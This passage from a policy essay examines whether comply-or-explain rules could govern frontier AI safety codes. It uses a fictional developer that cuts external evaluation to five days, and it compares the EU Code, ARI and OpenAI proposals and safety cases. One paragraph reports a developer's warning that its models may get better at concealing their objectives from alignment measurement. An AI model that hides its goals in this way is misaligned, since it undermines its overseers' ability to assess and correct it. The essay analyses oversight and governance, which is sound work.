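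Barzuza's best evidence concerns independent directors. For years, studies found that US companies with independent directors did no better than others, and many people concluded that these directors added nothing. Then a federal law and new stock exchange rules required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Later studies found that the companies forced to add them benefited more than those that had done so voluntarily. She found similar patterns elsewhere. Foreign companies from countries with weak investor protection, for example, gain the most from listing in the United States but are less likely than average to do so.

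In AI, a developer with few safety staff and a model behind schedule would have the most to gain from deciding that twenty days of evaluation was unsuitable for it. Barzuza's argument also suggests caution about early evidence on a safety practice. If the most careful developers adopt the practice first, it may seem to have little effect, even though it would do far more good at the developers that refuse it.

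Some evidence points the other way. Barzuza reports that small companies, for which governance measures cost relatively more, are less likely to adopt them, as one would expect if companies choose sensibly. Unusually poor performance also made companies more likely to accept some reforms. And many of the companies she describes could reject a practice without publishing a reason, whereas comply-or-explain would at least require a reluctant developer to disclose that it was not complying.

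Developers may also know less about their own systems than a board knows about its chair. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose visibility into its own operations, because its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic added that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives.

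Companies can also avoid learning about risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while following formal procedures. A developer with the same habit could overlook signs of a risk and then sincerely explain that testing for it was unnecessary.

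Premise 2 is more reliable for facts, such as how much a model has changed, than for judgements about how much risk is acceptable, because a developer has no special knowledge of how much risk other people should bear.

### Premise 3: a public explanation reaches readers able to judge it

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) names several groups that could make use of a good explanation: regulators, investors, companies that build products on a model, and researchers, who could learn where safety methods are weak from gaps that many developers share. All of them could understand, for example, an explanation that evaluators had ten days with a model because they had tested a nearly identical one in March.

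Departures from security recommendations are much harder to explain in public. Suppose a code recommends that no single employee should be able to copy a model's weights, and a developer departs from this because its storage system cannot enforce the restriction until June. A full explanation would reveal to thieves where the weakness is and how long they have to exploit it. A vague explanation would be safe to publish, but readers could not use it to judge whether the departure was justified.

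Dangerous capabilities raise the same difficulty. A developer might skip a biological test because earlier results already showed that its model could help with a particular step in making a pathogen. That could be a sensible reason, but publishing it would show malicious users which model to use. Schuett and colleagues also warn that publicising flaws specific to AI models could be harmful, since developers often don't know how to fix them.

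Developers could instead file their explanations confidentially, as the EU allows. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to submit safety cases even to a regulator that has no power to block or penalise the developers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Officials would learn what the leading developers do and could use this to write rules for less advanced systems.

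But much of the expertise is in private industry, so an official may be less able to judge a confidential explanation than a rival's engineers, who would never see it. Developers could also label an embarrassing reason as a security matter, and the public would have no way to tell.

Fear of lawsuits could make even harmless explanations vague. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). A lawyer with that in mind will probably want a short explanation, whichever provision it concerns.

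Premise 3 holds fairly well for provisions about who tested a model, when and for how long. For provisions about security and dangerous capabilities, the public may be able to learn only that a developer departed from them, and sometimes not even that. Someone with access to the confidential details has to judge the developer's reasons.

### Premise 4: readers can impose a cost

UK shareholders seldom punish a company for a poor explanation, though in most companies they could. Anthropic's public shareholders could not do so by voting, even if they all agreed.

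Anthropic sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board.

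*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If the company departed from a safety code and gave a worthless explanation, the founders would win by 50.1 to 49.9 even if every public shareholder voted against the directors responsible. Most of the directors would not be on the ballot, because the trust elects them. Public shareholders would decide the result only if most of the founders could not agree on how to vote, because the founders' votes would then be split in the same proportions as the public vote.

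The trust might be a better reader of the company's explanations than the shareholders. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the US government on national security. They can generally remove the directors they elect, so they could act against a board that accepted poor reasons for departing from the framework. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a good governance body but not a safety body.

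Anthropic's arrangement is unusual in its details, but many technology founders keep control of their companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with extra votes at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

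Investors can still sell their shares when a company departs from its safety framework. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of spending on computing power and will need more money, so a lower share price could hurt it. But investors would sell only if they disliked the departure, and they might buy more shares if it brought a profitable model to market a month earlier.

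Customers could refuse to buy from a developer with poor reasons, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that buyers find AI safety hard to evaluate and may care more about features and performance. It contrasts this with medicines, where doctors and patients strongly prefer products with proven safety and regulators reject those without it. Large business customers are better placed because they may inherit legal risks from a model and could ask about departures before signing a contract.

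The US government, one of Anthropic's most powerful customers, has punished the company for being too restrictive. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases.

Safety staff are hard to replace and can tell when an explanation is false. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that frontier developers are "gambling with our lives". A resignation can embarrass a company and warn outsiders, but the company also loses an internal critic.

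Insurers could charge more to a developer that departed from a code without good reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that this has considerable potential, and finds little evidence that the major developers are too poor to pay ordinary damages. But Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe. The United States faced a similar gap in coverage with nuclear power, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents. Kierans and colleagues observe that such a cap does not limit the damage itself.

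Courts can also penalise a bad departure, even from a voluntary code. Kierans and colleagues argue that US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not only by what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Many other tugboats had none either, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A developer that defended a short evaluation by pointing to its competitors' equally short ones could lose in the same way. However, a court acts after the harm has happened, and someone has to prove what caused it, which would be especially difficult if several companies' AI systems had interacted to cause the damage.

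Regulators have the strongest tools. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that they could publicly name developers that fall short, demand information, inspect sites and require audits. Premise 4 is true if a regulator with these powers is among the readers. Otherwise, its truth depends mainly on staff, courts and a few large customers. But a system in which a regulator could penalise a developer for giving weak reasons would be stricter than the UK's.

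### Premise 5: mistakes are limited and correctable

If shareholders wrongly let a poor chair stay, they bear most of the loss. They chose to own the company, they may have paid less for its shares because of its weak governance, and they can replace the chair at the next annual meeting. If a developer departs from a safety practice for poor reasons and this contributes to a pandemic or a major cyberattack, most of the victims will have had no say in the decision.

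Shareholders can have a financial reason to approve a dangerous departure even if they read the explanation carefully, know it is true and fully control the board. Suppose a departure saves a developer $200 million but creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The company is worth $1 trillion, all of which would go to the victims in a disaster. The shareholders' expected loss from a disaster is therefore $100 million, so the departure leaves them $100 million better off on average. Everyone else can expect to lose $900 million.

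Better explanations alone would not solve this problem. Chakravorti makes a related complaint about Anthropic's prospectus, which lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents as risks to the company. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about risks to other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people its conduct affects. Those people would learn more from such a statement, but they still would not have a vote.

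Investors and founders have some reasons to care about harm to strangers. A large index fund owns shares in thousands of other companies, which a catastrophe would also damage. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and presumably his reasons for wanting to avoid that are not only financial. These motives make reckless departures less likely, but the people at risk cannot force investors or founders to act on them.

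Some mistakes would also be impossible to undo. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights or a stolen copy. But a late report or an unusual document format could do little damage, and the developer could fix either within weeks. The risk from the same departure can also vary greatly with the model. Ten days of testing may be plenty for a minor update and far too little for a model that might be able to design a pathogen.

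A regulator that rejected a good explanation and insisted on a poor test because the code recommended it could delay a useful model and might not make it safer. This is a reason to choose carefully which practices to make compulsory. But if wrongly rejecting an explanation delays a model by a few weeks and wrongly accepting one could kill many people, a developer should have to offer more than a plausible reason.

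### A handful of companies in a race

UK regulators and shareholders have thousands of pages of company reports to read, but Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies building frontier AI at only five to ten. If ten developers each released four models a year and departed from five provisions each time, they would produce 200 explanations a year, or fewer than one per working day. Even the AI Office's small team could read them all, though checking them would be much harder.

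A small industry also brings regulators and developers close together. Schuett and colleagues think the two need to cooperate, because officials have to learn from the companies, but warn that an industry can capture its regulator. An official who depends on the same few companies for information may find it hard to reject their explanations.

Competition between these companies causes a problem that rarely arises under UK governance codes. When Marks & Spencer kept its chair, it gave rival retailers no reason to keep theirs. But if one AI developer cuts its evaluations to ten days, its competitors may fall behind unless they do the same. Each could then explain, truthfully and specifically, that a competitor had just released a similar model, and the twenty-day provision would have no effect.

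Developers already reason this way. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it wrote in its new policy that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's exception for a rival's less guarded release follows the same logic.

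Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race and chose between a safe and an unsafe option. Their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is a poor substitute for evidence from companies with billions of dollars at stake, but the result fits the reasons that developers give.

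*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains the incentive with a mathematical model. A laboratory that speeds up gets the full benefit of being early but counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. In the model, a common rule reduces risk much more than one laboratory's restraint does. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. A comply-or-explain provision starts as a common rule but stops being one when developers can excuse their noncompliance by pointing to each other.

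Public explanations might also help to slow a race. A developer that can see its competitors still giving evaluators twenty days has less reason to fear falling behind by doing the same. The participants in the experiment responded to their opponents' behaviour, so visible restraint might encourage more restraint. For this to work, readers would have to trust the statements of compliance, and the code would have to rule out a competitor's conduct as a sufficient reason for not complying.

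### Which provisions could allow an explanation

The premises hold for some provisions and fail for others. In the table, a mandatory floor means the requirements that no explanation can excuse.

| Kind of provision | Premises that hold | Premises that are weak or fail | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report formats and routine deadlines | 2, 3 and 5 | 1, because some of these can already be standard; 4, without a regulator | Public explanation, or a simple rule |
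| Testing methods and evaluators' access | 1; 2 for technical facts; mostly 3 | 4, without a regulator; 5, for the most dangerous models | Public explanation that a regulator can check and reject |
| Security of weights and details of dangerous capabilities | 1 for methods; 2 for technical facts | 3, because of secrecy; 4, without a regulator; 5 | Confidential proof that the alternative protects as well |
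| Minimum safeguards before training or releasing a model that could cause severe harm | 1 for methods only | 2, because of conflicts of interest; 4, without a regulator; 5 | Mandatory floor, with some choice of method |

Comply-or-explain is most useful for testing methods, because experts still disagree about them and a developer's objection might improve the code. It is least suitable for deciding whether a dangerous model needs safeguards at all. Whether it suits the twenty-day provision depends on the release. For a minor update, a public explanation might be enough to justify ten days. For a model close to a dangerous threshold, the developer should have to convince a regulator before release that ten days are enough.

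## How a comply-or-explain rule for AI safety codes could be written

Anyone drafting a comply-or-explain rule for AI has to decide what developers may depart from, what an explanation must contain, when it is due, who may read it, who checks it, and what happens if it is missing, false or inadequate. Suppose a fictional developer, Ashdown, releases its model Ashdown 5 in April 2027 after its external evaluators have had five business days with it. The EU Code recommends at least twenty business days.

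Five days is short even by the industry's standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists, largely from the companies' own survey answers, the longest continuous access each developer gave any outside evaluator before a release. It was two to three weeks for OpenAI, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind, and more than five weeks for xAI. The Code recommends twenty business days, or four weeks, which is longer than OpenAI gave any outside evaluator.

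### What developers may depart from

UK companies may depart from any provision of their governance code, however important. A safety code written that way would let Ashdown release a model without any outside evaluation, as long as it explained why. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says instead that "compliance cannot be optional", because the three leading developers have each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments. But if every provision were compulsory, Ashdown would have to wait another fifteen days even if its evaluators had nothing left to test, and a badly chosen figure would bind everyone until a regulator changed it.

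The EU Code's appendix on security offers a compromise by pairing each objective with a measure for achieving it. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of a model's weights to unmanaged devices, and the matching measure is access controls that raise an alert when someone tries. Under Measure 6.2, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a signatory may deviate from a listed measure, perhaps because its computer systems are organised differently. It must then use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify that alternative in its report on the model to the AI Office.

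A rule on evaluation could follow the same pattern. The mandatory floor would require developers to have qualified outsiders test any model that differs materially from one already tested, to give them enough time to do it competently, and to withhold the model from release while its risks remain unacceptable. Signatories to the EU Code already commit to all three, with an exception if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The number of days allowed for testing would be a provision that Ashdown could depart from. This arrangement would prevent the worst result of the UK system, which is that a candid explanation can excuse a bad practice.

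The Code's current wording on time is too loose for this purpose. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives twenty business days only as an example of a period "appropriate for most" risks and methods. Ashdown could decide that its model was an exception and claim full compliance without explaining anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a similar problem in developers' own documents, where vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

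A usable provision might read: "Before release, the developer gives each external evaluator at least twenty business days of continuous access to the version it will release, or to one that does not differ materially from it." The provision specifies the version because developers often share unfinished ones, and could otherwise count days that evaluators had spent on a much weaker model toward the twenty. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5's evaluators early checkpoints as well as the final candidates.

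Legislators could put the objectives in law and leave the figures to a code that experts can revise. Schuett and colleagues similarly ask, for each of nine safety practices, how specific legislation, regulation and voluntary standards should be. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Reviewers would learn from developers' explanations which provisions fit badly. Provisions that nearly everyone followed could become part of the floor, as the London School of Economics researchers proposed for company boards.

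A code could also include much more than most developers do now while relying only on practices already in use. A developer that adopted the best practices of each of its peers would score 54 per cent on the scale in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, three times the current median.

### What an explanation must contain

The UK listing rule requires companies only to give reasons for not complying, and the FRC's five criteria for those explanations are guidance. A safety code could make the criteria compulsory and add three requirements. First, the developer would have to say who made the decision and whether anyone senior objected. Second, it would have to say what would make it reconsider, much as signatories to the EU code must tell the AI Office under what conditions their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. Third, the evaluators would have to say whether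 they had enough time. A competitor's conduct would not count as a sufficient reason for departing from the code, because that would excuse a race.

Without such a rule, Ashdown might publish this:

> Ashdown worked closely with leading external evaluators, who had appropriate access to the model before release. We believe the length of this engagement reflected the nature of the model and evolving best practice.

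Any developer could say this about any model. Readers would not even learn that Ashdown had departed from the code. A strong explanation would need more space:

> We departed from Provision 12, which recommends giving external evaluators at least twenty business days of access. Redwell Labs tested Ashdown 5 for cyberattack risk for five business days, from 5 to 9 April 2027, and we released the model on 12 April. Ashdown 5 is Ashdown 4 with further training on programming. Redwell spent twenty days on Ashdown 4 last August, fifteen of them building its tests. It reused those tests this month and completed all 46. We released early because Ashdown 5 resists a jailbreak that people are using against Ashdown 4. Redwell had no time to devise new attacks, so its results may understate what the model can do. Until Redwell finishes, only 200 vetted customers can let the model run code. We will withdraw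 the model if Redwell finds that the model can break into a well-defended network unaided. Redwell keeps its access until 30 April, for a total of twenty business days. It will then publish its findings, including whether five days were enough. Our head of security opposed the early release, and the board's safety committee approved it on 9 April. External evaluators will have twenty business days with our next model before we release it.

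| Criterion | Weak version | Strong version | What a reader could verify in the strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and background | No provision, dates or number of days | Provision, dates, evaluator and earlier testing | Dates and number of tests, if Redwell confirms them |
| Convincing rationale | "Nature of the model", unexplained | Reused tests; jailbreak in current use | Whether the jailbreak works on each model |
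| Risks and mitigation | None | Results may understate abilities; limits on running code | Whether an ordinary account can run code |
| Timescale | None | Testing ends 30 April; next model will comply | Whether Redwell publishes, and how long it gets next time |
| Understandable and persuasive | Clear, not persuasive | Clear, mostly persuasive | Nothing; this is a judgement |

The strong version meets all five criteria, but Ashdown might still have been wrong to release the model. Ashdown does not explain why it couldn't fix the jailbreak in Ashdown 4 and hold Ashdown 5 back for another three weeks. Tests built for the old model might also miss the abilities that the new training added. An expert could raise both objections after reading the strong version, but would learn nothing from the weak one.

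Outsiders also cannot check how much Ashdown changed the model or whether the head of security really objected. They have to rely on Ashdown's account unless someone with access to the company checks it.

A short form could accompany the developer's written explanation, giving the provision, the recommended figure, the actual figure, the dates, the model version and the kind of access. The kind of access matters because an evaluator who can only send questions to a model learns less in twenty days than one who can also inspect its internal workings. Forms encourage box-ticking, but this one would take little time to fill in, and readers could use it to compare developers without interpreting their explanations.

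### When the explanation is due

If Ashdown reported once a year, as UK companies do, it might not explain its April release until early 2028, by which time it would probably have replaced the model. An annual statement would still suit standing arrangements, such as who sits on a safety committee. It could also list every departure from the code during the past year, so readers would notice if a developer's "temporary" departures kept recurring.

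Explanations about a particular model need to come sooner. EU signatories must give the AI Office their report on a model by the time they put it on the market. They may deliver it up to fifteen business days late if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they file an interim report. With the same allowance, Ashdown could wait until 3 May to explain its short evaluation, after Redwell had finished the full twenty days.

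Advance notice would give a regulator time to object, but it would slow releases and require developers to disclose their plans. It therefore makes most sense for models close to a dangerous threshold. If Ashdown had been required to give ten business days' notice, it would have had to file in March, before testing began, and the regulator could have told it to start testing sooner or release the model later. For a minor update, an explanation on the day of release would be enough.

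The rule would also have to define "release". The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff before the model's external tests were finished, while xAI completed its tests of Grok 4 before broad internal use. If only public release counted, Ashdown's staff could use a model for months before any outsider tested it, and the company would not have to explain the delay. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, counts internal use as deployment for this reason.

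### What the public can read

Developers could file two versions of each explanation, one public and one confidential. Ashdown's public version would be the text above. The confidential one would add the names of the tests, the scores and the details of the jailbreak. The main drawback of the EU's gap analyses is that only the AI Office can judge them. A public version would avoid this, and keeping the details confidential would avoid giving attackers a guide to the model.

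Ashdown would have an incentive to remove too much from the public version. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would let developers redact their reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that these categories could cover almost anything. She proposes a fixed list of contents, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and an unredacted copy for a regulator.

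A comply-or-explain rule could also bar developers from redacting certain facts. A developer that departed from a provision on evaluation time would have to publish the provision, the recommended number of days and the actual number. For the security of model weights, where even naming the provision might help a thief, developers might publish only the number of departures. The regulator would need staff to settle disputes and very good security of its own, because its records of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target.

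### Who checks it

In the UK, nobody outside the company has to check most explanations before publication. The easiest improvement for AI would be to get information directly from the evaluators. EU signatories must tell the AI Office what access they gave their external evaluators, or arrange for the evaluators to tell it themselves. If direct reporting were compulsory, Redwell would report its own dates and Ashdown would gain little by exaggerating them.

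Evaluators are not fully independent, though, since they may hope for more work from the same developer. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's evaluators needed its approval to publish results of tests done before GPT-5's release, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system card. Google DeepMind paid its external evaluators and did not name them. A rule could forbid contracts that prevent evaluators from reporting how much time and what access they had.

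An auditor could check more of Ashdown's account. Homewood and colleagues describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive compliance reviews. In a minimalist review, an accounting firm checks sources such as organisation charts and public documents, which would not show how long Redwell had the model. A comprehensive review adds technical and operational evidence, such as monitoring systems and staff interviews. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, so a reviewer might learn what the head of security really thought.

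Such reviews take up employees' time and can create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Developers can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

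American states disagree about whether to require AI developers to use outside assessors. California's legislators added compulsory third-party assessment to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The final law, like New York's, only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside assessors, while Illinois requires developers to use them. A comply-or-explain provision would fall between these two approaches, because a developer that used no assessor would have to say why.

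Outside evaluators could also work inside a developer year-round. ARI's blueprint includes a government version, in which a dedicated team would examine each developer's safety practices. ARI modelled it on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest American banks.

Embedded evaluators could tell much sooner than an annual auditor whether an explanation was true. An evaluator embedded at Ashdown would probably hear about the five-day evaluation before the release. But if Ashdown chose the evaluators and negotiated their terms of access, checking the explanation might fall outside their scope. If Redwell also had staff embedded at Ashdown, it would be checking an account of its own work, so another organisation should check the explanation.

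These people might not have to decide whether Ashdown's reasons were good enough. ARI would let approved private firms check whether developers follow their frameworks, once enough competent firms exist, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks are adequate. ARI would also route the firms' fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of revenue a firm could earn from one developer, and rotate the examiners. A comply-or-explain rule could divide the work the same way, with private reviewers checking the facts and officials judging the reasons.

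### What follows a bad explanation

A missing explanation is the easiest to deal with, because an official can notice it without judging anything. The regulator could fine Ashdown, but a developer expecting large revenues from a new model might simply pay. Barring general release until the developer had filed its explanation would be more effective.

False statements need heavier penalties, but the rule should not punish honest mistakes. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer is liable for knowingly false statements in its confidential filings, but not for errors it finds and corrects in good faith. Each developer must also name an officer responsible for its framework. If Redwell had had the model for only three days, that officer would have a strong personal reason to correct the figure before Redwell did.

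A truthful but inadequate explanation is the hardest case, and the one UK regulators can do least about. Publishing a criticism would be easy, but Ashdown could ignore it. ARI suggests halting development or deployment while a safeguard's adequacy is disputed. Developers could not ignore a halt, but if officials were slow, it could also delay a harmless model for weeks and push developers to comply with provisions that suited them badly.

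The regulator could also take intermediate steps. It could return Ashdown's weak explanation and ask for a specific one within a few days. If the second attempt were no better, it could require Redwell to complete its twenty days before anyone else used the model. If Ashdown gave the strong explanation, the regulator might only require the company to keep the limits on running code until Redwell had finished. Ashdown had already promised to do this, so the condition would only make that promise binding.

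Developers may need some leniency when a code is new. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office recognised that signatories might need time to implement measures such as those on cybersecurity. It would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation immediately after signing as a broken commitment. A comply-or-explain rule could allow the same leniency for a fixed period, while still requiring developers to list the measures they had not finished implementing.

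Developers could still keep their explanations vague for fear of being sued, since Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can carry weight in negligence cases. If Ashdown 5 later helped someone attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers would quote the developer's admission that its tests might understate the model's abilities. Keeping explanations out of court would encourage candour, but it would deprive victims of evidence. As a compromise, lawmakers could specify that explaining a departure is not an admission of wrongdoing, while leaving courts free to consider the facts. Signatories to the EU Code already recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

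### Limits on compelled statements in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most tolerant of requirements to state facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. A requirement to publish how many days evaluators had would probably pass this test.

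A requirement to give reasons is more open to legal challenge. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment allowed the securities regulator to require companies to say why they had bought back their own shares, although the rule failed on other grounds. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation.

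Confidential filing might not solve the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a law that required companies to write reports on how their online services might harm children and to give those reports to the state on request.

Ashdown's explanation of its testing seems closer to the share buyback case, because it concerns the company's own conduct. A duty to discuss whether a model spreads political disinformation would be closer to the X case, so an American code would need the most care with harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers. Lawmakers could reduce the free-speech risk by asking the company for facts and its actual reasons, without making it call its own release unsafe. A compulsory twenty-day minimum would raise fewer free-speech problems than a duty to explain a shorter period, because it would regulate Ashdown's conduct rather than its speech.

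### How current proposals treat departures

Under ARI's blueprint, developers could not depart from the federal minimum standards by explaining why. They would have some choice above that minimum, because each developer's framework would describe how it tests for each risk and why its methods are sufficient. If the standards required twenty days of testing, Ashdown would have to provide twenty days. If they only required adequate testing, Ashdown could argue that five days were enough, and government examiners would decide whether it was right.

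Under OpenAI's June blueprint, developers would assess severe risks, apply safeguards and "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managged". They would have to explain the risk that remains, but not their departures from an outside code. According to Khan, the annual audits would test compliance with the developer's own framework. If Ashdown had promised nothing about evaluation time in its framework, it would not have to account for the missing fifteen days.

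Under OpenAI's blueprint, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would also evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan contrasts this with a proposal that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests.

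A compliance review has no procedure for excusing a departure either. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers might delay certain actions until they comply in key areas, which is closer to treating a failure to comply as a breach than as a departure to be explained.

Safety cases allow much more freedom. *Safety cases for frontier AI* divides them into four parts: a safety objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which it holds. In one example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The developer may use any method, but reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. In a safety case for Ashdown 5, the five-day evaluation could be a weakness in the evidence.

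Industries such as energy and transport turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question assurance based on fixed design rules. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because they are very hard to write well or review properly. There is little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners think they do. Safety cases also give the public no simple figure to compare with what a developer did. A code could therefore keep its public twenty-day provision and ask for a confidential safety case only when a developer departs from that provision with a potentially dangerous model.

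| Proposal or rule | What developers must meet | Room for explained departures | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | Binding federal minimum standards | None below the minimum | Government |
| OpenAI blueprint | Mainly the developer's own framework | No outside provision to depart from | Auditors, and CAISI without power to block |
| Compliance reviews | The developer's own framework | None | An outside reviewer |
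| Safety cases | A safety objective | Any method, if the argument convinces | A reviewer, then the decision-maker |
| EU Code's security measures | An objective for each listed measure | Yes, if the alternative meets the objective | AI Office |

None of these proposals applies comply-or-explain to frontier AI by name, and a search found no others that do. However, developers already produce something similar to a statement of compliance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. If the framework also listed the provisions OpenAI does not follow, with reasons, it would contain most of what a comply-or-explain statement does.

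The EU Code's rule on security measures is the closest existing equivalent to comply-or-explain. It differs in that any alternative must work as well as the listed measure, and developers justify their alternatives to the AI Office without having to publish them. The Commission could extend the rule to the time evaluators get by making the twenty days a firm provision and asking signatories to publish any shorter period and their reasons for it.
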